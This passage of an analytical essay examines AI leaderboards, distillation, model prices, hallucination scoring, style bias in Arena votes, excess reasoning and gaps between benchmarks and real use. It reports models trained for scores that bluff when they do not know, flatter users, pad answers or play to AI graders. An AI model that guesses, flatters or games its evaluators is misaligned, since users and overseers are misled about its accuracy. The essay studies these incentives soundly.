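Developers would have reasons to build large models even without rankings, most obviously because some customers will pay for them, above all for programming. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. They therefore built their benchmark, GDPx, from 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. If other benchmark designers think the same way, high scores and large models will go together because benchmarks test the same lucrative work that large models are built for. The correlation alone would then be no evidence that developers care about rank.

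Developers also use their own models. If a stronger model speeds up AI research, it can repay its cost inside the company even if few outsiders buy it. Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 for running machine-learning experiments in a loop and says it can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, which has little use in an office but could be very useful in an AI laboratory. GDPx includes "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as one of its fields. Marketing copy and a benchmark's list of topics are weak evidence of why a company trained a model, but the motive is plausible and doesn't depend on leaderboards.

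The third reason bears most directly on ordinary users. A large model can serve as the teacher of a small one, in a process called distillation. Take an email that reads, "Why did you invoice me twice, and where is my refund?" A human label might simply say "complaint". A large model might give a 70% probability to "complaint", 25% to "invoice" and 5% to "order", and training then adjusts the small model's probabilities to match. The usual measure of the mismatch is

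loss = −(0.70 log q₁ + 0.25 log q₂ + 0.05 log q₃)

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the small model's probabilities for the three labels. The loss is lowest when they equal the teacher's. The small model learns which answer is best and also how close the others came, so each example teaches it more than a single label would. Language models learn in the same way from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or, when those aren't available, from the text the teacher writes.

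The developer pays once to train the teacher, and the student may then answer billions of requests. Even if a flagship's only use were to make a light model accurate enough for the company that sorts a million emails a day, that company would save $4,740 a day compared with using the flagship directly. An expensive model at the top of a ranking can therefore benefit people who never use it, even if the developer built it to rank first.

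### How soon the gains reach cheap models

Recent releases suggest that cheaper models can quickly match more expensive ones. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in November, matching GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of its cost per task, roughly eleven weeks after Astra's release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 at half the price. By September, Artificial Analysis had Opus 5 one point ahead of Fable 5, at $2.34 per task against $3.14.

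Estimates of the market-wide fall in prices vary widely. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year. The investor Tunguz (2026) cites a study in which the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell about tenfold a year, and a talk summarised by Conffab put the fall at 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months. The estimates probably differ so much because the OECD averages over many kinds of model, while the others follow the price of reaching a fixed score. A customer who switches whenever a cheaper model comes along will get the faster decline, but one who stays with the same model may get none.

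A fixed score may also overstate how well cheap models have caught up. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests are harder, which could explain some of the change. Some developers may also have trained their models on material close to the old public tests.

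None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation. Faster chips and better training methods also make a given score cheaper, and Sol could have caught up with Astra without being distilled from it. Sol also isn't all that cheap. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, twenty times the price of GPT-6 Luna. The office with a thousand emails probably didn't need Astra's ability at any price, so it needs the lightest models to improve too.

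### How to tell rank from the other causes

The pursuit of higher rankings explains why developers offer the highest effort settings better than it explains why they build larger models. A max setting costs a developer little to offer and adds benchmark points at a price most customers would find absurd. A larger model requires a huge investment, which developers have other good reasons to make. This is a judgement about plausibility, and better evidence could overturn it.

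Sales data for each effort setting would help show why developers offer a max setting. If customers with hard problems buy a large share of their tokens at max, the setting has a commercial purpose, but if hardly anyone except testers uses it, rank is the likelier explanation. Models kept inside a laboratory are also informative, because they earn their developer no public rank. A company that trained a very large model, used it for research or to teach smaller models, and released only the smaller ones would show that it had reasons for scale other than rank. Comparing the computing power developers devote to such internal models with what they devote to public flagships would give some idea of how strong those reasons are.

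Changes to a leaderboard are the best test of whether developers follow it. In October Artificial Analysis dropped three benchmarks from its index, including GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations, and added two, one in coding and one in science. Customers' needs did not change that day, so if later models improve unusually fast on the new tests and stop improving on the discarded ones, developers are probably following the index. The publication of cost per task since June is a weaker test, because complaints about bills would push developers to use fewer tokens anyway.

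GPT-6 Astra is slight evidence against the critics. When GDPval-AA still counted toward the index, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also took 24 turns per task at its highest setting, compared with Sol's 45. OpenAI may not have intended to trade a higher score for fewer turns, but a company that cared only about rank would presumably have let the model take more.

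## Can pursuing scores make a model worse for everyday use?

Customers can't turn off a habit that a model picked up in training as easily as they can turn down an effort setting that costs too much. If a benchmark gives points for lucky guesses, or voters prefer long and flattering answers, a developer that trains for the score may end up selling a model that also bluffs or pads its replies in office work. The concern here is that customers get the model trained for the score, unlike with Llama 4, where Meta tuned one version for Arena's voters and released another.

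### What a guess is worth

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student sitting an exam. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. They asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

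Students who get one point for a right answer, and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank, should never leave a blank. More generally, let *p* be the chance that a guess is right and *k* the number of points that a wrong answer costs. The expected score from guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing pays only when

p > k / (1 + k)

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), a guess earns 0.2 points on average, more than declining would. Guessing on 100 such questions earns an average of 20 points and produces an average of 80 wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns (k = 1), the average score for a guess is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model should decline unless its chance of being right is above 50%.

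An office has its own value of *k*. In the earlier example, a misfiled email cost a dollar of a clerk's time. Suppose the model can also mark an email "unsure", and the clerk then spends 30 seconds, or 25 cents, sorting it by hand. Compared with marking it "unsure", a correct label saves 25 cents and a wrong one costs an extra 75 cents. So *k* is 3, and the model should label an email only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model trained to maximise its score on an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers would label every email.

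Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is Humanity's Last Exam, and a refined version of it is part of the Intelligence Index. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The researchers doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much, because a model that bluffs would still score better on most of the other benchmarks. They would rather change how existing benchmarks are scored and state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, as some national exams have done. A single model could then be bold when mistakes matter little and cautious when they matter a lot.

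The paper establishes an incentive to guess, but doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from it. Some hallucination would happen even without leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Benchmarks don't create those errors, but they may help explain why later training doesn't remove them.

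Customers also sometimes want a model to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the example of coding new features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so *k* is close to zero for the customer as well. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or a filing deadline has no similarly quick way to check the answer.

### How often the leading models guess

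Artificial Analysis has a test that does penalise wrong answers. Declan Jackson, William Keating and two colleagues at the firm introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version asks 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and the model has to answer without tools such as web search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule with k = 1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also defines a hallucination rate:

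hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had the highest accuracy when version 1.1 came out, with 68% of its answers right. Its net score was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong and the remaining 10% were partly right or declined. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

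The table shows the hallucination rates of several leading models in autumn 2026 alongside their scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The index scores are from November, except Argon's, which is from October.

| Model and effort setting | Intelligence Index score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 59 | 50% |
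| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 57 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50 | 4% |

A model evidently doesn't need to bluff to rank first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon at the top of both the Intelligence Index and AA-Omniscience in late October. Guessing less has even helped Google climb. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credited part of that model's gain on the index to fewer hallucinations, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had cut its hallucination rate by 38 percentage points. But a model can also do very well while guessing a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra now ranks above Carbon with a hallucination rate more than five times as high. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) pointed out that Carbon itself scored nine points higher than Argon on the index, while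 its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%.

Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is the better model for factual questions depends on *k*, the harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right answer does. Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate imply that it got nearly 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong. Fable gave about nine more right answers per hundred questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if *k* is below about 0.5. With the office's *k* of 3, Carbon would score about 45 points and Fable about 2.

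The Intelligence Index now discourages guessing on these questions. A model might know 60 of 100 answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on all 40, its accuracy rises to 68% but its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declines to answer them, its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is zero. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, so the model earns 6.8 index points if it guesses and 6 + 5 = 11 if it declines. If accuracy had the full 15%, guessing would earn more points than declining, 10.2 compared with 9.

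The 4.2-point difference is larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Sol. Changing the scoring of an influential ranking is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for, and here it clearly reverses the incentive, but only in one part of the index. HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, still counts only right answers, so a guess there can't lower a model's score.

Models have improved a good deal on this test. In November 2025, according to *AA-Omniscience*, the two most accurate models were Grok 4 and GPT-5. Each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore got about 49% of the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a light model, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, for a net score of about −6. An office that couldn't check the answers would have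 been slightly better off with Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though it gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5. By the following autumn, Carbon had a net score of 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

These are hard questions, and a model that invents an answer to one of them may still summarise an attached report accurately. In ordinary use, many chatbots can also search the web, which reduces hallucination. But Kalai and colleagues note that a benchmark that doesn't penalise wrong answers still favours guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

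OpenAI publishes its own, much lower hallucination rate, which isn't comparable with the Artificial Analysis figure. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the published rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of the available model's performance. Such a large and quick revision makes the rate hard to interpret, but its place on the launch page suggests that OpenAI expects customers to care about it.

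### Answers that win votes

A leaderboard based on votes can penalize a wrong answer only if the voter notices the mistake, and people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters prefer answers that agree with them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested deliberately flawed answers and found that raters judged factual errors less harshly than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

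Arena's organisers had reason to suspect something similar in their own votes. In August 2024 the small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, while Claude ranked lower than many users' experience suggested it should. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether length and formatting could account for this. Their approach adds style to the formula that turns votes into ratings. With length as the only style feature, it becomes:

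P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s × d))

Here *d* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *s* is how strongly voters favour length. Arena estimates *s* and the models' strengths, *a* and *b*, from the same votes. If *s* is positive, a model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets a lower strength than its raw results would suggest. Headings, lists and bold type each have their own term. The correction changed the ranking, and LMSYS's original post, *Does style matter?* (2024), called the effect of style strong.

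Even a mild preference for style could change the order of the top models. If two models are equally good, but voters choose one 55% of the time just because its answers are longer, that model would lead by about 35 points on Arena's scale. That is more than twice the gap between third and seventh place in November 2026.

Arena later extended the correction to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that recent models appeared more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and added the number of emojis and the sentiment of each answer to the list of style features. One would expect models to become more expressive if developers were training for votes, though developers might also have been responding to their own customers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also has a method of style control.

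The correction can remove too much or too little. As Arena acknowledges, the analysis is observational, and cheerful answers may also tend to be better answers. Longer answers can be better too. A recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer than one that leaves it out, and it deserves to win. The correction could therefore take away points that a model has earned. It could also miss some flattery, because Arena can correct only for features it measures, and a model can agree with a user's mistake in a neutral tone. Arena could estimate the effect of flattery better by randomly showing visitors either a plain or a flattering version of the same answer.

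Some users like a warm manner, so warmth alone is hardly a flaw. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, enough people missed it that the company brought it back. Warmth becomes a problem when it crowds out something the user needs more, such as being told that the figures in a spreadsheet don't add up. The best style also depends on where the answer goes. A visitor to Arena may like a friendly sentence and a bulleted list, but a program that sorts email needs only a one-word label such as "invoice".

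AI judges can reward style as well. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, AI models compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Argon by 120 Elo points on analysis and by 293 on presentation. An office may well want better-presented documents. The effect on the ranking was also small, because Carbon's overall gain of 126 points on AA-Briefcase was worth slightly less than one point on the Intelligence Index.

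GPT-6.2 Astra is a more worrying case. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the user feedback he saw was negative. He wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. His readers are probably heavier users than most, and people with complaints are more likely to write in. But when Altman announced the model, he conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". A chief executive has little reason to say this at a launch unless users are likely to notice the problem. These comments suggest that a model can rank second on the Intelligence Index and still be unpleasant to use, though they don't show that training for benchmarks was the cause.

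### Too much reasoning about easy questions

A developer that trains only for accuracy has no reason to remove 500 extra reasoning tokens per answer if they help the model get one hard question in a hundred right, even if they don't help with the other 99. Users then have to wait for those tokens even when they ask something simple, such as what time it is in Lisbon.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether 33 models could keep their reasoning short on easy questions and still reason enough on hard ones. The researchers combined simple mathematics and general questions from 72 domains with harder problems, including 11 kinds of reasoning task, and adjusted each model's accuracy for the amount of reasoning it used. None of the models got the balance right. Reasoning models often spent hundreds of tokens on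 the simplest questions without getting more of them right, while models that didn't reason were faster and cheaper but did too little on the hard problems. Developers had left users to choose between the two kinds of model for every question.

Users would probably notice the delay more than the cost. GPT-6 Astra generated about 39 tokens per second at its max setting, so 300 unnecessary tokens would take about eight seconds. At Fable 5.2's price, they would cost 1.2 cents.

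A model that decides for itself when to reason can avoid most of this waste, but it will sometimes misjudge a question. Suppose an office sends 1,000 requests, of which 100 are hard, and a model that always reasons uses 1,000 reasoning tokens on each. An adaptive model recognizes 90 of the hard requests and reasons only about those, and it gets five of the other ten wrong as a result. This saves 910,000 tokens, worth $36.40 on Claude Fable 5.2 but only 46 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5. If each mistake costs a dollar, the total of $5 is well below the saving on Fable but far above the saving on Haiku. For the cheapest models, then, excess reasoning is mainly a problem of speed.

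It can also be hard to tell which questions are easy for a model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten trials the model answered two or three. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, reliably got such questions right by spelling the word out letter by letter. Language models process text in tokens rather than letters, so what looks like overthinking to a person may be the only way for the model to reach the answer.

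Newer models give users more control over response times. In Artificial Analysis's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began answering after 3.3 seconds at its low setting and 267 seconds at max. Customers no longer have to switch models to avoid the longer wait, but they still have to know that the setting exists. Some developers have also cut the number of tokens their models use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent on its coding index, and in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

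Google's recent models are less efficient. Gemini 4 Argon, the model that guesses least, averaged 62,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Developers who tried Carbon told Huxiu's writer that it generated text two to four times more slowly than Argon. These figures all come from demanding work, so they don't show how long the models reason when asked to reword a memo. Running the easy half of OptimalThinkingBench on the current models at their default settings would be a simple way to find out.

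Developers can also make a model too brief. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests how well models answer questions about software. Artificial Analysis found that the newer model scored lower because it was more likely to leave out key facts. OpenAI's effort to save tokens may have contributed, but the test results can't confirm this.

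## Do benchmarks test what people use AI for?

Artificial Analysis could tell that GPT-6.2 Sol was leaving out key facts because it tested how well models answer questions about software. When nobody tests a kind of work, a model can get worse at it without its score dropping in any ranking. How often this affects ordinary users depends on how many of their requests resemble the tasks in benchmarks.

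### What people ask for

Developers hold the fullest records of how people use AI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, studied consumer use of the chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. They used software to sort the messages by topic so that no researcher had to read them. The sample was 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users sought practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, in about 28.3% of the messages, help with writing in 28.1% and information in 21.3%.

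National Review reported that about two-thirds of messages seeking help with writing, or about 19% of all messages, were requests for ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for example by correcting or translating it. Such requests have no single right answer, and neither do many others. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as giving the chatbot a task and 11% as expressing a thought or feeling.

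OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers individuals' free and paid plans from July 2024 to September 2026. Each month, an AI model assigns one of 23 labels to each of a million messages, using the 2025 study's instructions, and OpenAI groups the labels into seven topics. Rijo (2026) compared the first month with the last in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

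| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, estimated that about another fifth of messages were for looking things up, so guidance, writing and looking things up together still make up roughly 70%.

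The fall in the share of chats about programming and work partly reflects what OpenAI counts. If the total number of requests had tripled, the number about programming, maths and data would hardly have changed, even though their share fell. OpenAI also leaves out business accounts and Codex, its agent for coding and other work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use within OpenAI. Some of the work missing from the chat records has presumably moved to Codex.

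The shares are also less exact than their decimal places suggest. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, pointed out that the new series doesn't match the old one. In the 2025 study, non-work messages made up more than 70% of the total by June 2025, but over a year later the new data put their share at 67.8%.

Independent data show a similar pattern of everyday use. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, volunteers in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, and a language model assigned each of 3.4 million conversations from adults to one of 28 subjects. Health was the largest subject, at 10.2% of conversations. People asked a question in four in five of the health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%. A separate count that included emotional support put health at 22%, so the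 share depends heavily on how researchers define health. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

People use Claude more for work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classified what people got from conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for recipes peaked at six in the evening.

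### Why the records differ

Chat records and API records come from different customers, so neither represents all use of AI. Anthropic (2026) described its chat data as capturing consumers and its API data as capturing mostly businesses. For example, a company that sorts a million emails a day adds a million requests to the API record and none to the chat record, while someone who spends an evening on a cover letter appears only in the chat record.

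Even within chat, the share of use that goes to each task depends on whether one counts conversations or tokens. In the work conversations that Anthropic studied, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times the median, or at least fifteen times as many as an explanation. If 5% of conversations were for building apps and the rest were for explanations, the app conversations would use about 44% of the tokens.

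The Intelligence Index is a better guide to where money is spent on AI than to what most people use it for. It gives coding a quarter of its weight. That looks far too much compared with the 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests that concern programming, maths and data, but it may be about right for an AI developer that bills by the token.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) tried to match uses to benchmarks directly. They started with a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers and over four million prompts to Claude, already labelled using a US government database of job tasks. The 100 most common tasks covered more than half of the prompts. Miller and Tang sorted these tasks into six abilities: technical assistance, reviewing work, generating content, summarising, finding information and structuring data, such as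 converting a list of references to another citation style.

They then looked for tests of each ability among the benchmarks that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large developers used. As of May 2025, they found no major benchmark for reviewing work or for structuring data. For the other abilities, Miller's article about the study, *What are people actually doing with AI* (University of Sydney), recommends tests with realistic tasks. One of them, Facts-Grounding, checks whether a summary sticks to its source document.

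Reviewing was the second most common ability, at 58.9%, behind technical assistance at 65.1%. The figures total more than 100% because a task could involve several abilities. They also reflect Claude's early adopters, whom Anthropic describes as highly technical. But the gap in reviewing doesn't depend on Claude's users, because many ChatGPT messages also ask for changes to the user's own text.

Newer tests fill part of the gap. AutomationBench-AA sets tasks in simulated office programs, which probably involve a fair amount of sorting and moving data. AA-Briefcase tests whether a model can produce a good report, which is a different skill from finding the faults in someone else's. A direct test of reviewing could plant ten errors in a report, then count how many the model finds and how many correct sentences it flags by mistake. The second count matters because a model that found nine errors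 but raised forty false alarms would be a nuisance in most offices.

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026), Liu, Xie and Jiang compared about 6,000 questions that people had asked chatbots about climate change with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark generated from textbooks. The chatbot questions came from two public collections of conversations and from a climate chatbot for the French public. A language model labelled each question by topic, by what the person wanted (the intent) and by the form of answer they would expect. It could give up to three labels of each kind, with more weight on the first. For example, a question with two topics counted two-thirds towards the first and one-third towards the second.

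Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of the real questions. The benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the switch to cleaner energy. Looking up facts accounted for about 60% of its weight on intent, roughly 40 points more than in the real questions, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing. The benchmark also required mainly short or multiple-choice answers, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists. These differences in intent and answer format remained when Liu and colleagues compared only the questions about atmospheric science, so topic choice doesn't explain them.

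ClimaQA is a graduate-level science test, so nobody should expect its questions to resemble the public's. The study would have been stronger if it had covered more than one benchmark. Its most useful finding may be that the three sets of real questions had very similar mixes of topics, and that questions people asked each other on Reddit also resembled those they asked chatbots. Benchmark designers could therefore learn a good deal about ordinary demand from public forums, without access to a developer's private records.

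Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for missing material inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, or concepts, each with an automatically written label. For each concept, they calculated

coverage = the concept's activity on the benchmark / average activity of all concepts on the benchmark

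A value of 1 means average coverage. The main experiment ran ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the coverage across them. A small number of concepts received most of the coverage. One of the ten best covered was English Premier League football, especially the Manchester clubs. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were effectively missing, including legal concepts and some about the assistant's own role and instructions.

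The method shows what a set of tests covers, but not whether people need what is missing. The Rutgers data provide some evidence of need. About 7.8% of the conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. That is about 4% of all conversations, so a gap in legal material could affect many people. However, the ten benchmarks are mostly older, and a newer set might have different gaps.

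### Tests built from ordinary work

Samsung built a benchmark from the kinds of request its own staff make. For *TRUEBench*, Park, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how people used an in-house assistant, then had more than 40 annotators write realistic requests. The published set has 1,329 requests in 12 languages, covering 44 tasks. Each comes with a checklist that includes expectations the user wouldn't bother to state. For example, someone who asks for a translation assumes it won't add or drop any meaning.

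A response passes only if it meets every item on the list, and a conversation passes only if every turn does. OpenAI's o3 model grades the responses. None of the 31 models tested passed 70% of the requests. Park and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but only 67.3% on TRUEBench.

That comparison exaggerates the difference. A model that has a 93% chance of meeting each of five independent items will meet all five only 70% of the time (0.93⁵). The strict rule makes sense when one error ruins the result, as when a contract is translated into the wrong language, but less so for a memo that needs one small correction. A 67% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that a third of the answers were useless.

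GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark on which Artificial Analysis based GDPval-AA, starts from occupations instead. It has models produce work that professionals would recognise, such as a report or a spreadsheet. These tasks are much closer to office work than a mathematics exam is. But the benchmark leaves out uses outside work, which make up about two-thirds of consumer ChatGPT requests. Its original version also gave the model a complete brief and only one attempt, so a model could do well and still be poor at taking corrections. Anthropic found that a chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or an article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth.

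The AI Consumer Index, from the data company Mercor, covers some of what GDPval omits. Its first version, in December 2025, tested help with shopping, food, gaming and do-it-yourself jobs. These are all familiar household uses, but the index left out health, the largest subject in the Rutgers data. Answers to health questions are much harder to mark than shopping lists, because a good answer depends on the patient.

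### Does a hard exam predict ordinary quality?

Benchmarks don't have to resemble everyday work to be useful. A school might use a difficult exam to pick a good tutor, even if the exam doesn't test the ability to explain fractions to a ten-year-old. If models that do well on one test usually do well on others, a hard exam may be an inexpensive and reliable guide to how well a model drafts letters.

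TRUEBench gives this argument considerable support. Park and colleagues compared the models' pass rates with their scores on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other explains, was 0.831 for MMLU-Pro and 0.727 for GPQA Diamond. These values correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.85. A customer who knew only a model's exam results could make a decent guess at how well it would handle office requests.

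The guess is much less helpful for choosing between similar models. If the 31 pass rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from MMLU-Pro, with its R² of 0.831, would typically be off by √(1 − 0.831) × 15, or about 6 points, and one from GPQA Diamond by about 8. An error of that size hardly matters when two models are 30 points apart, but it is much larger than the gap between two flagships that are a point or two apart.

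Some models ranked very differently on TRUEBench than on the two exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Microsoft's small Phi-4 came 13th and 8th on the exams but only 24th on TRUEBench, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came 16th and 19th on the exams and 9th on TRUEBench. Park and colleagues suggest that models optimised for conventional benchmarks may fail to meet the practical requirements of real work. Open models tended to do worse on TRUEBench than expected from their exam scores. TRUEBench's use of 12 languages might explain some of that gap, if developers trained the open models mainly on English.

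All of these models are old, and the correlations could have changed as developers trained for particular tests. The correlations also don't show whether a difference between models matters to the customer. In the earlier email example, the flagship was worth its higher price if it made at least five fewer mistakes per thousand emails than the light model. Exam scores can suggest that the flagship is probably more accurate, but they can't show whether it would make five fewer mistakes per thousand emails or only one. On an easy task, both models may be nearly perfect even if their scores in graduate physics are far apart.

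### From the API to the chat window

Even a well-chosen benchmark may not test the product people use. Testers usually send their questions through the API, but most people type into a chat window, where the developer adds hidden instructions and may process the request differently. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026.

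They sent the same questions from nine benchmarks by both routes, within seconds of each other, and ran every question five times. To keep the cost down, they used 858 questions that represent six large benchmarks, plus samples from three others that test social bias, factual knowledge and flattery. They asked each question in a new chat, with memory and other personal features turned off.

All seven systems scored lower in the chat window than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash with extra reasoning to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Answers were also a little less consistent in the chat window, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

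The effect on rankings was larger. The average rank correlation between the two routes was only 0.52, where 1 means an identical order. It was lowest where the systems' scores were closest together. On MMLU, where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On questions from AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. As with the exams, a benchmark can separate good models from bad ones much more reliably than it can rank the best ones.

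The largest single gap between chat window and API scores was on a test of flattery. The questions came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark that takes posts from people asking whether they behaved badly in a dispute and pairs each with a version that reverses right and wrong. A model that sided with the writer both times was flattering them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the chat window than through the API. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice use the chat window, so an API score would have given them too good an impression of the model.

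Wang and colleagues tried to find the cause by adding publicly circulated copies of the developers' hidden instructions to the API requests. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat window, but it barely reduced the gap in accuracy. Changing the reasoning settings didn't close the gap either. The researchers couldn't confirm that each developer ran exactly the same model in the API and the chat window, so some of the gap may come from differences between models.

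The study used standard test questions, so it can't show how much worse, if at all, a chat product is at rewording an email. It also asked Gemini not to search the web and turned off the tools in ChatGPT and Claude, though these features may well make the products more useful. But its results are relevant to choosing between a light model and a more expensive one. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the cheaper Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API. In the chat window, Haiku was ahead by 0.7 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

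## When is a cheaper model good enough?

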